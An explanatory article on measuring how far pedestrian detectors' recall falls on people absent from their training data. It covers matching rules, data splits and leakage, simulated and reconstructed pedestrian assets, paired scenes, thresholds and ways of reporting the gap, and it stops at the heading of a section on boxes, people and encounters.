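# Testing pedestrian detectors on people they were not trained on: how far recall falls and what the fall means for safety

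## What a detector does and what makes a pedestrian unseen

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding people in sensor data, usually camera images, and marking where they are. Cars rely on it for automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision, and automated vehicles need it wherever they share a street with people on foot. Almost all current detectors are deep neural networks, which learn what a person looks like from examples rather than from written rules. Developers collect images, draw a rectangle around every person in them, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its output matches the rectangles. However large the collection is, the car will encounter people, clothes and streets that are not in it.

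To test a detector on unseen pedestrians, testers keep some people, or whole kinds of people, out of the training data. They then compare how often the detector finds them with how often it finds people who were in the data. Researchers largely agree on what counts as finding someone, but they agree much less on what counts as unseen, and they use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in work on separate problems.

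### From an image to hits and misses

An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Most of the network, called the backbone, turns the grid into features, which are numbers for each region of the image that respond to edges and textures and, in deeper layers, to larger shapes such as a torso or a pair of legs. Smaller groups of layers, called heads, convert the features into boxes around possible pedestrians. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) assembled a generic detector from common parts. One of its heads marks the centre of a pedestrian, another gives the height and a third corrects the position. Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which ranks it from most to least person-like. The score is not a reliable probability, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that four in five such boxes are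 right.

The raw output usually contains several overlapping boxes for one person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it heavily. A confidence threshold then removes every box with a score below a chosen value, and the remaining boxes are the detections.

Testers grade detections by comparing them with annotated boxes, rectangles that each mark one pedestrian in one frame. The predicted and annotated boxes rarely match exactly, so testers measure intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotated box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector boxes only the person's legs, the lowest 40 rows. The overlap is 1,600 pixels and the total area is 4,000, so the IoU is 0.4. Testers usually require an IoU above 0.5, so this box does not count as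 finding the person.

Matching starts with the highest-scoring detection and works down. An annotated box with a matching detection is a hit (a true positive), an annotated box without one is a miss (a false negative), and a detection that matches nothing is a false alarm (a false positive). When two detections in a frame fit the same person, *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), a large benchmark, counts the higher-scoring one as a hit and the other as a false alarm.

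Take ten images that contain five annotated boxes between them, for pedestrians A to E, and a detector that outputs six boxes:

| Score | What the box covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian A, IoU 0.8 | hit |
| 0.90 | pedestrian B, IoU 0.7 | hit |
| 0.80 | a tree trunk | false alarm |
| 0.60 | pedestrian C, IoU 0.7 | hit |
| 0.45 | the legs of pedestrian D, IoU 0.4 | false alarm |
| 0.40 | pedestrian E, IoU 0.6 | hit |

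At a threshold of 0.5, the top four boxes remain. Recall, the share of pedestrians present that the detector finds, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 40%. One false alarm in ten images gives 0.1 false positives per image (FPPI). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps all six boxes, raises recall to 80% and doubles FPPI to 0.2. Pedestrian D is still missed, and the box around D's legs now counts as a second false alarm.

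The detector is the same in both cases; twenty points of recall came from the threshold alone. For that reason the recall gap, which is recall on seen pedestrians minus recall on unseen ones, means something only with the same detector, threshold and matching rule on both sides. (Five boxes are of course far too few to estimate anything, a matter for the statistics of the test.)

Testers usually fix the number of false positives per image (FPPI) before they compare recall, because a detector that boxed every tree and lamp post would miss very few people. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 FPPI as a reasonable working point. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a study of person detection for farm machinery, calculates that with a camera running at 7.5 frames a second, 0.1 FPPI is nearly one false alarm a second, while 0.001 FPPI is about one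 every two minutes. A braking function could not act on every false alarm at the higher rate, so designers filter the detector's output, for instance by requiring a box to persist over several frames.

Average precision and the log-average miss rate summarize a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. Precision is the share of detections that are right, 3 out of 4 in the example at a threshold of 0.5. Average precision is the mean over all pedestrians of the precision at each hit down the list of boxes, with zero for each pedestrian the detector never finds. In the example, it is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5, or about 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes of object, and in some benchmarks over several IoU rules too. The log-average miss rate, common in work on pedestrians, is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine FPPI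 values between 0.01 and 1. Both figures are convenient for ranking detectors, but neither gives the recall at the single threshold a car uses.

Recall is also better suited than mAP to comparing groups of people. Each hit or miss involves a particular pedestrian, so testers can compute a miss rate for one group alone. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a fairness analysis of pedestrian detectors, does this by dividing a subgroup's misses by the total of its hits and misses. Precision and mAP also depend on false alarms, which, like the one on the tree trunk, belong to no group. To report either measure for children, testers have to decide which false alarms to include, and there is no natural way to choose.

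Recall also depends on which people are counted. Benchmarks commonly exclude people who are very small in the image or mostly hidden, so missing them does not lower recall. The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a benchmark of street scenes, keeps only boxes at least 50 pixels high with at least 65% of the person visible. Feifel and colleagues object that this rule can drop someone who stands directly in front of the vehicle. The same person can also be counted many times. Someone in view for three seconds at ten frames a second yields thirty annotated boxes but is only one pedestrian instance, and detecting that person in every frame is much weaker evidence than detecting thirty different people.

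### How new is a new pedestrian?

A pedestrian is unseen if the training data do not contain that person. Some unseen cases are much harder than others, so it helps to order them by difficulty.

The lowest level of novelty is a new frame of a person who was in the training set. Video frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so a tester who assigns frames to training and test sets at random will put the same person in the same clothes into both. That person counts as seen even if the test frame is new, and recall on such people measures memorization at least as much as the ability to detect new pedestrians.

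The next case is a new person who resembles people in the training images, such as another adult in jeans and a dark jacket on a similar pavement. This person is unseen, but most researchers would still call the image in-distribution, meaning that it could plausibly have come from the same source as the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is a convention. Only the training images are indisputably in-distribution, and any wider boundary is a subjective choice.

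A pedestrian can also be unseen because they belong to a new appearance type, a group of people who look alike in some nameable respect and are absent from the training data. Typical examples are children, wheelchair users and road workers in reflective clothing. According to *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026), ISO 8800, a standard on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, mentions size, age and pose among the respects in which training and test data should be diverse. The paper also cites an example from ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which deals with risk from insufficient performance rather than faults. In that example, a person on a skateboard moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data, and the detection algorithm ignores them. Here the person's motion is new, but a detector that works on single frames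 has no access to speed. The skateboarder might therefore be ordinary for that detector but outside the speed range of the tracking software that uses its output.

A new city, camera or simulator is a larger change, because the light, road surface, lens and annotators' habits can change along with the people. A simulator draws its pedestrians from a stock of 3D models, called assets. Adding an asset to the same simulator changes only the person, whereas moving to a different simulator changes how every pixel is rendered. If recall falls after one of these larger changes, the new pedestrians may not be the main cause.

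The extreme case is an object of another class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to classify pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists, which may label a deer as a car with high confidence. A vehicle should avoid hitting the deer too, but a pedestrian detector is correct to draw no box around it. Recall on pedestrians is undefined for the deer because it is not a pedestrian.

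An "out-of-distribution pedestrian" is therefore a person who is unlikely under the distribution behind the training data. New appearance types normally qualify, as do pedestrians from a new city, camera or simulator if the change is large enough. The woman from the training data does not qualify when she appears in a new frame, and by the usual convention neither does the man in the dark jacket. The deer is out-of-distribution but is not a pedestrian. Whether a pedestrian qualifies depends on the training set, so a wheelchair user can be out-of-distribution for one detector but not for another. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) apply the same reasoning to rare driving situations in general in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, concluding that a case stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training data.

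Guérin and colleagues mention a less ambiguous definition, on which a set of images is OOD when the model's accuracy on it drops below a chosen limit. This definition would not work for a recall test, because it would make it true by definition that recall falls on OOD pedestrians. Testers have to establish novelty from the training data before they run the detector.

The literature also classifies novelty by whether the class itself is new. In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) treat data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X, here images, and labels Y, here classes. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but the set of labels does not, so a familiar class looks different. Under semantic shift, P(Y) changes too, typically because a new class appears. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates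 covariate shift with driving at night, where only the appearance of familiar classes differs, and semantic shift with a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle class. The deer is also a case of semantic shift. An out-of-distribution pedestrian, on this definition, is always a case of covariate shift, because "person" remains the correct label.

Schmidt and colleagues draw the line differently, reserving "covariate" for changes that affect the whole image, such as fog, and counting unknown variants of known categories as semantic. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) also lists novel attributes of known classes under semantic shift. The first wheelchair user on an otherwise familiar street is therefore a covariate shift under Yang and colleagues' rule but a semantic shift under Schmidt and colleagues'.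 Even the label-based rule depends on the label set. Nitsch and colleagues list "Officer" as a separate class in one of their driving datasets, and a police officer would be a semantic novelty for a network trained without that class. The label-based rule is still more useful for recall tests, because it groups together all the cases in which there is a person to find and a right answer to give.

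### Finding the person and flagging the novelty

"Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance" can refer to two different abilities. The first is generalisation, the detector's ability to draw a box around a pedestrian unlike those in its training data, which is measured by recall. The second is OOD detection, in which an additional piece of software, called a monitor, flags inputs unlike the training data so that the vehicle can slow down or hand over control. It is measured by the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor flags and the share of familiar ones that it flags by mistake. Much of the confusion between the two abilities comes from the word "detection", which can mean finding a pedestrian or recognising that an input is unfamiliar.

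Suppose a man in a carnival costume of feathers and gold cloth is on a street that the training data cover well. The detector boxes him with a score of 0.9. A monitor compares the features inside the box with those of pedestrians in the training data and raises an alarm because they are far apart. Both work as designed, although the alarm concerns a pedestrian whom the recall test counts as detected. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls such cases benign novelty. In the opposite and worse case, a woman in everyday clothes steps out from between parked cars and the detector does not box her. The image as a whole looks like thousands of training images, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs raises no alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues call a miss without any warning a silent failure.

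Guérin and colleagues distinguish inputs that resemble the training data from inputs on which the model is right. The two sets overlap, but a model can also be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones.

Whether a detector should generalise or give a warning depends on the kind of shift. However well a network generalises, it cannot correctly label a class it does not have, so the best it can do with the deer is give a warning. An unfamiliar person does belong to a class the network has, so the developer wants the detector to label them correctly. Yang and colleagues accordingly note that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test generalisation and semantic shift to test OOD detection. Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should also flag covariate shift. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) lists studies that treat all inputs with covariate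 shift as in-distribution, others that treat them all as OOD, and more recent ones that decide case by case, in one proposal by whether the model's prediction is correct.

Results from out-of-distribution (OOD) object detection need careful reading as evidence on unseen pedestrians, because the field mostly concerns what happens after the detector has drawn a box. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, define the task as deciding whether each detected box covers an object of a known class. Their example is a giraffe that the detector labels as a horse. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) states that the method it describes does not aim to produce boxes for unknown objects. Some benchmarks, including *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), do count overlooked objects, but these are objects of unknown classes. A pedestrian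 whom the detector misses has no box, so a method that judges boxes cannot detect that miss. A high score in this field is therefore compatible with any recall on unseen people, including very poor recall.

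## Building a test set of held-out pedestrians

The tester starts by writing down which people the vehicle must handle, before seeing where the detector fails, because someone who knows its failures can no longer choose test pedestrians impartially. The list follows from the operational design domain, the roads, speeds and conditions for which the developer designs the vehicle, and should include people whom street images rarely show. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* describes a 2017 dataset of people in orchards from the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC). The dataset includes workers who crouch, stand on ladders or lie in the grass after a fall. Urban benchmarks mostly show people standing and walking, so a test population copied from them would have left these workers out.

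The tester next turns the statement into a list of appearance types, for instance by age, clothing, posture and mobility aid. Types overlap (a child can wear a reflective vest), so each pedestrian instance needs a label for every property. The tester then counts the instances of each type to find any that are too small to divide, such as a type with only three instances.

What to hold out depends on the claim the test has to support. Holding out individual people tests whether the detector can detect new people of types in its training data. Holding out a whole type of pedestrian tests whether it can detect a type it was not trained on. Holding out a place tests the detector on new people and new surroundings together.

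To measure the recall gap, the tester also needs a comparison group of seen pedestrians in new images. Recall on the training images would be too high, which would make the gap look larger than it is. In a simulator, the tester can render a seen asset in a new scene. On the road, the tester can't bring the same passers-by back, so the comparison group usually consists of new people of seen types.

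Holding out a type of pedestrian requires removing every training image that contains one, not just deleting the boxes. Training treats every unmarked part of an image as background, so leaving in a wheelchair user without a box trains the detector to ignore wheelchair users.

The tester splits the data before any training or tuning, then checks for leakage, meaning any route by which test data reach the training process. The tester then freezes the test set by fixing the list of files and annotations and logging every run. NREC's rules allow a run on the test set only after all tuning is complete. Until then, developers use a separate validation set. The NREC team expected results on the validation set to look slightly better than they should, because they had tuned some settings on it. If developers study the misses on a frozen test set and change the training data in response, the pedestrians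 in that set become development data, and the next test needs new ones.

### Where to cut the data

Suppose a test car films a postal worker in 60 frames as she crosses a street, passes her again half an hour later, and films her the next day delivering mail in another district.

| Unit of the split | How she can end up in both training and test data |
|---|---|
| Frame | Some of the 60 frames go to training, the others to test |
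| Sequence | The first pass goes to training, the second to test |
| Place | One district goes to training, the other to test |
| Person or asset | She cannot, if the tester recognises her in every recording |

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured how leaked test images affect recall. They trained a detector on five driving sequences from Cirrus, a Volvo Cars dataset, and tested it on 1,790 images from two others. Average recall was 0.469. They then replaced some of the training images with copies of 10% of the test images and retrained the detector. Over ten repetitions, recall averaged 0.563, and with every test image in the training data it reached 0.800. Exact copies inflate recall more than neighbouring frames do, and the figures cover road objects in general, so the inflation for pedestrians may differ. Still,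 leaking 179 images raised recall by nine points, which is enough to hide a real drop of that size.

The same team split KITTI, a widely used driving benchmark, by file number, using the first 5,231 images for training and the remaining 2,250 for testing. They checked for overlap with a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for similar-looking images. The codes were identical in 851 pairs of a training and a test image, and about 27,000 pairs were close enough to count as similar, compared with 47 in the Cirrus split. Babu and colleagues also propose deliberately leaking some test images into the training set. If the scores barely rise, the original split may already have had leakage. But a detector that already performs well has little room to improve, so the hash is better evidence. Because the hash compares whole images, it will not detect the same person against a different background,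 such as the postal worker in front of another house.

Researchers have counted the people who appear in both the training and test sets of datasets for pedestrian attribute recognition, the task of naming someone's clothing, sex or luggage from a cropped image. *Rethinking of Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2020) found 1,106 such people in PETA, a dataset that its makers split at random. They accounted for 57.7% of the test images, and results on the remaining people confirmed that earlier scores had been too high. A 2021 paper with the same main title puts the share at 31.5% or more for RAP2, where some images lack identity labels. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of an archive of time-series data, gives the general rule that data should be split by subject when testing whether a model recognises a class in new subjects.

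Splitting by sequence doesn't separate the people in training and test data when one person appears in several recordings, which is normal in staged data. NREC filmed each volunteer in one outfit over a series of consecutive videos, called a log set. A split by video would have put the same person in the same clothes into both training and test data, so the team kept every log set whole. They grouped log sets with similar dress and divided them among training, validation and test data in a ratio of about 2:1:1, aiming for variety of dress, subject, pose and weather in each part.

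This careful split rules out the worst leak. But only eleven people appear in the dataset, and none of the stated rules keeps each person in a single part. Aiming for varied subjects in each part even makes overlap more likely. The same volunteer could appear in a blue jacket in training and in a white shirt in the test. Good recall on this test set is evidence that a detector can handle new recordings and outfits, but much weaker evidence that it can handle new people.

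Splitting the data by place addresses a different leak, in which a model remembers a location. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving planners, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a regional split with an overlap of 0.2%, trained planners on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. Planners with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the regional split, while a planner without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. One planner's score fell by 6.9 points in places where a drive from the original training set had passed and by 0.7 points elsewhere. These numbers can't be carried over to pedestrian detectors, but a detector can also learn the background of a familiar crossing, so a new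 person at an old crossing may be an easier test than it seems.

Regional splits can change the mix of locations in a test set. Las Vegas rose from 33.5% to 55.6% of the NAVSIM test set, so Poh and colleagues compared planners on identical scenes. A recording can also cross the boundary between two regions. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a study of map prediction, assigns each sample in such a recording by its position. That is reasonable for maps, but samples taken within a second of each other could put the same pedestrian on both sides of the split. Splitting by whole city is safer, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, does this. Even then, volunteers or crew members who travel with the test car can appear in every city.

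Splitting by person is the only rule that supports calling test pedestrians "unseen", but it requires identities, which road recordings rarely include. The practical substitute is to group recordings by drive, day and area, leave a gap in time and distance between the training and test recordings, and then search the cropped images of people for close matches between the two sets. Someone has to check the closest matches by eye. The people left in the test set are very probably unseen, and the test documentation should describe them that way.

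A simulator can record each pedestrian's identity automatically, but it is easy to split the data by the wrong identifier. In *Instance Segmentation in CARLA*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues give every pedestrian in a scene its own number. Two pedestrians with different numbers can be copies of one 3D model, so splitting by number could put the same model in both the training and test sets. The split should use the name of the 3D model instead. Their training, validation and test images also share one virtual town and one library of pedestrians, which suited their aim of measuring distances but would not suit a test of unseen people. The SMIRK emergency-braking demonstrator, discussed later, is an example of a complete project that splits its simulated pedestrians.

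### Four sources of unseen pedestrians

Fresh road recordings are the most realistic source and give the tester the least control. The tester chooses the route, the hour and the camera, but not the people, who appear about as often as the vehicle will meet them. The recordings take driving and annotation, and far more of both for rare types of pedestrian, because most of the new footage shows adults walking. Fresh recordings can mislead when the season or the camera has changed since the training data was collected, because the people are then not the only thing new to the detector. Some people, such as regular commuters, may also appear in the old recordings.

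Testers can stage recordings to get the rare cases. NREC placed each volunteer at standard positions in the orchard row, standing and crouching, and had people cross in front of the vehicle at three distances. Four campaigns over three years produced more than eight hours of video and 76,662 labelled images, all of the same eleven people. Safety also limits what can be staged. NREC simulated every fall with a mannequin, so its recall on falls was not measured on real people. If all the wheelchair users in a test set were filmed on one afternoon in one car park, the detector's result also depends on the car park. Public datasets cover a few rare groups, such as people with mobility aids, and can save a tester some of this work.

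Simulator assets offer exact control of position, pose, light and distance, and the software draws the annotated boxes automatically. Extra images take little effort to produce, but each new asset must be bought or modelled. A catalogue of assets can also look more varied than it is. *CARLA-BSP* (Wielgosz, López and Riaz, 2023) reports that all the pedestrians in version 0.9.13 of CARLA, an open driving simulator, are built on four basic skeletons (a woman, a man, a girl and a boy), with variations in clothes, hair and skin colour. The paper's dataset uses these pedestrians in 396 scenes with 225,327 annotated frames. A held-out asset may therefore share its skeleton with several training assets and differ from them mainly in its clothes, so high recall on it is weak evidence that the detector will recognise new bodies. Rendered people may also look too unlike real ones for the result to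 hold on the road.

The catalogue therefore limits what a simulator test can measure. If it contains no wheelchair user, the tester cannot hold one out. If it contains only a few children, holding out half of them weakens the training data and still leaves only a few different bodies to test on, however many frames the computer renders. A larger catalogue does not help if nearly all the additional assets are adults.

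Reconstructed assets are a way around the catalogue. Instead of modelling a person by hand, the tester scans someone or extracts a passer-by from a driving log. Cao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asset Harvester*, present NVIDIA's system for the second method. It works in stages:

1. The software follows the 3D box around a person through the log, crops the camera images to that person, and discards views that are occluded or poorly aligned.
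2. From what remains it picks a few views from angles as different as possible, often only one.
3. An image-generating network produces 16 views from all around the person, including sides that no camera recorded.
4. A second network converts the views into a 3D model made of small coloured blobs, called Gaussians.
5. Other software inserts the model into a 3D reconstruction of a real drive and adjusts shadows and colours.

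Stages 3 and 4, together with encoding the images, take about six seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, owners of large log archives can extract many individual pedestrians from data they already have.

Such assets can mislead in several ways. The network may have generated the person's back without having seen it, and the result will tend to resemble the people in the network's training data. The quality filters discard blurred and half-hidden views, which are often the hardest for a detector. People are also rendered less accurately than cars. Cao and colleagues compared renderings from a single input view with real views they had kept back, using a distance between image features on which lower is better. Pedestrians scored 0.176 and passenger cars 0.083. To animate a pedestrian, the system first uses an image editor to redraw the person in a neutral pose,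 which may change further details. Finally, a person from a log is unseen only if that log was not in the detector's training data. Testers who use their own company's archive need to check this first.

Scans avoid most of the guesswork because cameras record the person from all sides. But each scan needs a willing subject and equipment, so scans, like staged recordings, are few in number. The two methods combine well, with logs providing variety and scans covering the rare types of pedestrian that matter most.

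### Rendering the same scene twice

Separate test sets of seen and unseen pedestrians nearly always differ in other ways too. The unseen pedestrians may stand farther away, or more often behind parked cars. A paired design removes these differences. The tester renders a scene with a seen pedestrian asset, renders it again with an unseen one at the same point, in the same pose and under the same light, and runs the same detector on both images.

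Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, show that an unpaired comparison can mislead. They trained a network to mark pedestrians pixel by pixel in CARLA images and compared its overlap scores (IoU) for different pedestrian assets. Two assets scored about 0.16 to 0.20 below the four best. The team then matched each pedestrian with a pedestrian from another asset that had similar distance, visibility and size in the image. For the first weak asset, the difference shrank to between −0.03 and 0.05, because that asset had appeared in harder situations. For the second, the difference grew slightly, to between 0.22 and 0.24.

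The two assets had similar raw numbers, and only matching revealed that one of those numbers reflected a problem with the asset itself. The study is limited evidence about recall because it left out pedestrians the network missed completely and because the assets were in the training data. Neither limit changes the finding that similar raw numbers can hide a problem with one asset. Gannamaneni and colleagues matched existing images because they considered rendering new ones too expensive for a large analysis. However, matching controls only for recorded properties, while rendering both assets in the same scene also holds constant the properties nobody thought to record, such as a lamp post behind the person's head.

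Pairs also let the tester see where the loss occurs. Suppose the detector finds the seen pedestrian in 180 of 200 scenes and the unseen one in 168. Two unrelated sets would give only the recall figures, 90% and 84%. With pairs, the tester might learn that the detector found both people in 162 scenes, only the seen one in 18, only the unseen one in 6 and neither in 14. The tester can then inspect the 18 scenes where the detector missed only the unseen pedestrian. The 14 scenes where it missed both are hard for reasons that the two pedestrians share.

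If the unseen asset in a pair is a child and the seen one an adult, the child covers fewer pixels and disappears more easily behind a car. That difference belongs in a test of children as a type, but it would distort a test of unfamiliar clothing, where both assets should have the same build. If one asset is reconstructed, the other should come from the same process. When a tester leaves a filmed adult in the scene and swaps in a reconstructed stranger, the detector may respond to flaws in the reconstruction. Each side also needs many assets, because pairing controls only for the scene, and one unseen person may be hard to detect just because of a grey coat. Staged recordings allow a rougher version of pairing, in which different people walk the same path past the same vehicle.

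### What the network saw before training

Even a perfect split covers only the data that the developer controls. Most detectors have backbones pretrained on huge collections of images, largely from the web, and these may include the types of pedestrian that the tester holds out. A detector could therefore have trained on images of wheelchair users even if none appear in the driving data. NREC's own detector started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs, and the team noted that all the leading methods needed similar pretraining.

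Searching the pretraining data helps only in part. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found overlap between training and evaluation images within every dataset it analysed. By a loose measure, the overlap was 3% for the 2017 validation images of COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Most of the 2014 validation images are also in the 2017 training set, so a developer can leak test images into training simply by pretraining on the 2017 edition and testing on the 2014 one. Such searches look for matching images, so they will not find another photograph of the same person, let alone every photograph of a person in a wheelchair. For many pretrained networks, the training images are not public.

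Training a detector from random weights rules out exposure to the test pedestrians through pretraining, but usually produces a weaker detector than the one in the car. Using new assets or recordings made after the pretrained network was finished rules out earlier exposure to those individuals, but not to people of the same types. Most projects can honestly claim only that the test pedestrians were "absent from the driving data", and should name the pretrained network. That claim is often enough for a decision about one vehicle, since the vehicle will use the same pretrained weights. It is not enough to show that detectors in general can find kinds of people they have never encountered.

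### Checklist

- Write down the population and the appearance types before looking at any results.
- State whether the test holds out people, types or places, and choose the comparison group of seen pedestrians.
- Split by person or asset, and by place as well if the data allow it.
- Remove whole images when holding out a type, including images with unmarked people in the background.
- Search for near-identical frames and for matching people, and check the closest matches by eye.
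- Count instances on each side, not frames.
- Use paired scenes wherever the source allows them.
- Name the pretrained network and what is known of its data.
- Freeze the set, log every run, and replace the pedestrians once their misses have guided training.

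## Measuring the recall gap and its uncertainty

Once the test set is frozen, measuring the recall gap takes one run of the detector and a subtraction. The result depends on the confidence threshold, the matching rule, the unit counted and the pedestrians included, so the tester should fix all four before the run. It also depends on which people happened to be in the test set. With only a few dozen people, this chance variation can be larger than the gap itself.

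### One threshold for both groups

The tester sets the confidence threshold on validation data that include no images from either side of the comparison, then keeps it fixed. If the detector comes from a finished vehicle, the tester uses the vehicle's threshold. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents off beaches, likewise tries several thresholds for each model on the validation set, selects the one with the best F2 score (an average of precision and recall that gives recall more weight), and uses it unchanged on the test set.

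The test uses a single threshold because a car cannot determine whether the person ahead was in its training data, so it cannot switch to a more lenient setting for people it was not trained on. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) show in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* how a second threshold can hide a fall in recall. They ran a common detector, YOLOv8x, on street images and chose a threshold on clear days that would keep misses within 20% of objects. At that threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for the night images brought misses back to 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Reporting only recall after this retuning would have shown no gap. The study tested a change of light on road objects in general, not new people, but retuning can hide a gap for unseen pedestrians in the same way.

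Testers can also retune the threshold by accident if they fix false positives per image (FPPI) at 0.1 on each test set separately, because each set then gets its own threshold. If the unseen pedestrians were on quieter streets with fewer objects to confuse the detector, their set gets a lower threshold, which raises recall for a reason unrelated to the people. It is better to choose one threshold that gives 0.1 FPPI on validation data, then report the FPPI it gives on each test set.

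A threshold chosen on the test data also fits the chance features of that sample. For example, in *Efficient Precision Control in Object Detection Models* (2025), which deals with counting ovarian follicles, thresholds picked to reach a precision of 0.4 on one sample gave widely varying precision on new data, with a median below 0.4.

With a fixed threshold, recall on unseen people can fall even though the detector still draws boxes around them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in new surroundings, notes that correct detections can receive low scores, so the threshold removes them. Mean average precision (mAP) can hide this loss. Suppose that seen pedestrians score between 0.7 and 0.9, unseen ones between 0.4 and 0.6, and all false alarms below 0.3. Every hit ranks above every false alarm in both groups, so average precision is 1 for both. But with a threshold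 of 0.5, the car misses every unseen pedestrian who scores below it.

Another drawback of comparing mAP alone is that it can be highest with no confidence threshold, a setting that no car could use. *Confidence Score* (Wenkel, Alhazmi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated detectors on the COCO photographs at thresholds from 0 to 0.95 and found that mAP fell steadily as the threshold rose. The standard COCO evaluation considers only the 100 highest-scoring boxes in an image and barely penalises false alarms with low scores.

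Detector rankings can also change with the metric. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the detector with the highest mAP found 1,465 of 1,511 apples at a fixed threshold and raised 920 false alarms. Another found 1,445 and raised 745, which gave it the better balance of precision and recall. Whether 20 more apples are worth 175 more false alarms depends on how serious each kind of error is, which mAP does not measure.

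### When a badly placed box counts

Unfamiliar body shapes make a detector's box more likely to fall below the usual intersection over union (IoU) threshold of 0.5. Suppose a detector trained only on adults draws an adult-sized box, 40 pixels wide and 100 high, for a child whose annotated box is 24 wide and 60 high. If the feet are in the right place, the boxes overlap by 1,440 pixels and cover 4,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.36. The child counts as missed at a threshold of 0.5 but as detected at 0.3.

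Both answers are defensible. A braking function that estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box would place this child correctly, so a lenient rule suits it. A function that has to predict whether the child will leave the car's path also needs an accurate width. The tester should choose the rule that fits the function and also report recall under a second rule. If the gap is 8 points at an IoU of 0.5 but 1 point at 0.25, most of it comes from poorly drawn boxes rather than missed people, and the two problems need different fixes. Some projects, such as the SMIRK braking demonstrator, define their own rule.

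Badly placed boxes also add to the false positives. Feifel and colleagues argue that these disturb a vehicle less than boxes in empty space, and sort false positives into three kinds. A scale error is the wrong size, but its centre is roughly right, within 20% of the annotated box's width and height. A localisation error overlaps a pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.25 but does not count as a match. Every other false positive is a ghost detection, with no pedestrian nearby. The oversized box around the child is a localisation error because its centre lies 20 pixels above the child's, more than the 12 allowed for a scale error. If the tester fixes the number of ghost detections per image instead of the number of all false positives, poor boxes around unseen people no longer count towards the limit.

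### Three ways to state one gap

Suppose recall is 99% on seen pedestrians and 97% on unseen ones. The tester can call this a fall of 2 percentage points, a relative fall of about 2% (2 divided by 99), or a tripling of misses, from 1% to 3%. All three are correct, but they can rank detectors differently, as a second detector with lower recall shows:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on seen pedestrians | 99% | 80% |
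| Recall on unseen pedestrians | 97% | 70% |
| Fall in points | 2 | 10 |
| Relative fall | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Misses multiplied by | 3 | 1.5 |

A test report should give the fall in recall, in percentage points, as its main figure. Its uncertainty is easy to calculate, and its meaning is plain: a fall of two points means that the detector misses two more people in every hundred. The fall is also defined when the detector misses nobody in the seen group, while the ratio of misses would require dividing by zero. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* discusses the same problem in medicine and lists reporting only the absolute difference as one of the current recommendations.

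The relative fall is useful for comparing results across benchmarks whose starting recall differs widely. A loss of 10 points is a 25% fall for a detector that started at 40%, but only a 12.5% fall for one that started at 80%. When starting recall is near 100%, the relative fall almost equals the fall in points, so reporting it adds little.

The ratio of misses is relevant to risk because the people the detector misses are the ones in danger. All else being equal, detector A is three times as likely to miss an unseen pedestrian as a seen one. But the ratio doesn't show how common misses are, since a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% is also a tripling. It is also unstable when misses are few. If detector A missed 1 of 100 seen people and 3 of 100 unseen ones, one more miss in the seen group would cut the ratio from 3 to 1.5. The tester should report both recalls alongside whichever figure they emphasise,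 so that readers can calculate the others.

### Boxes, people and encounters

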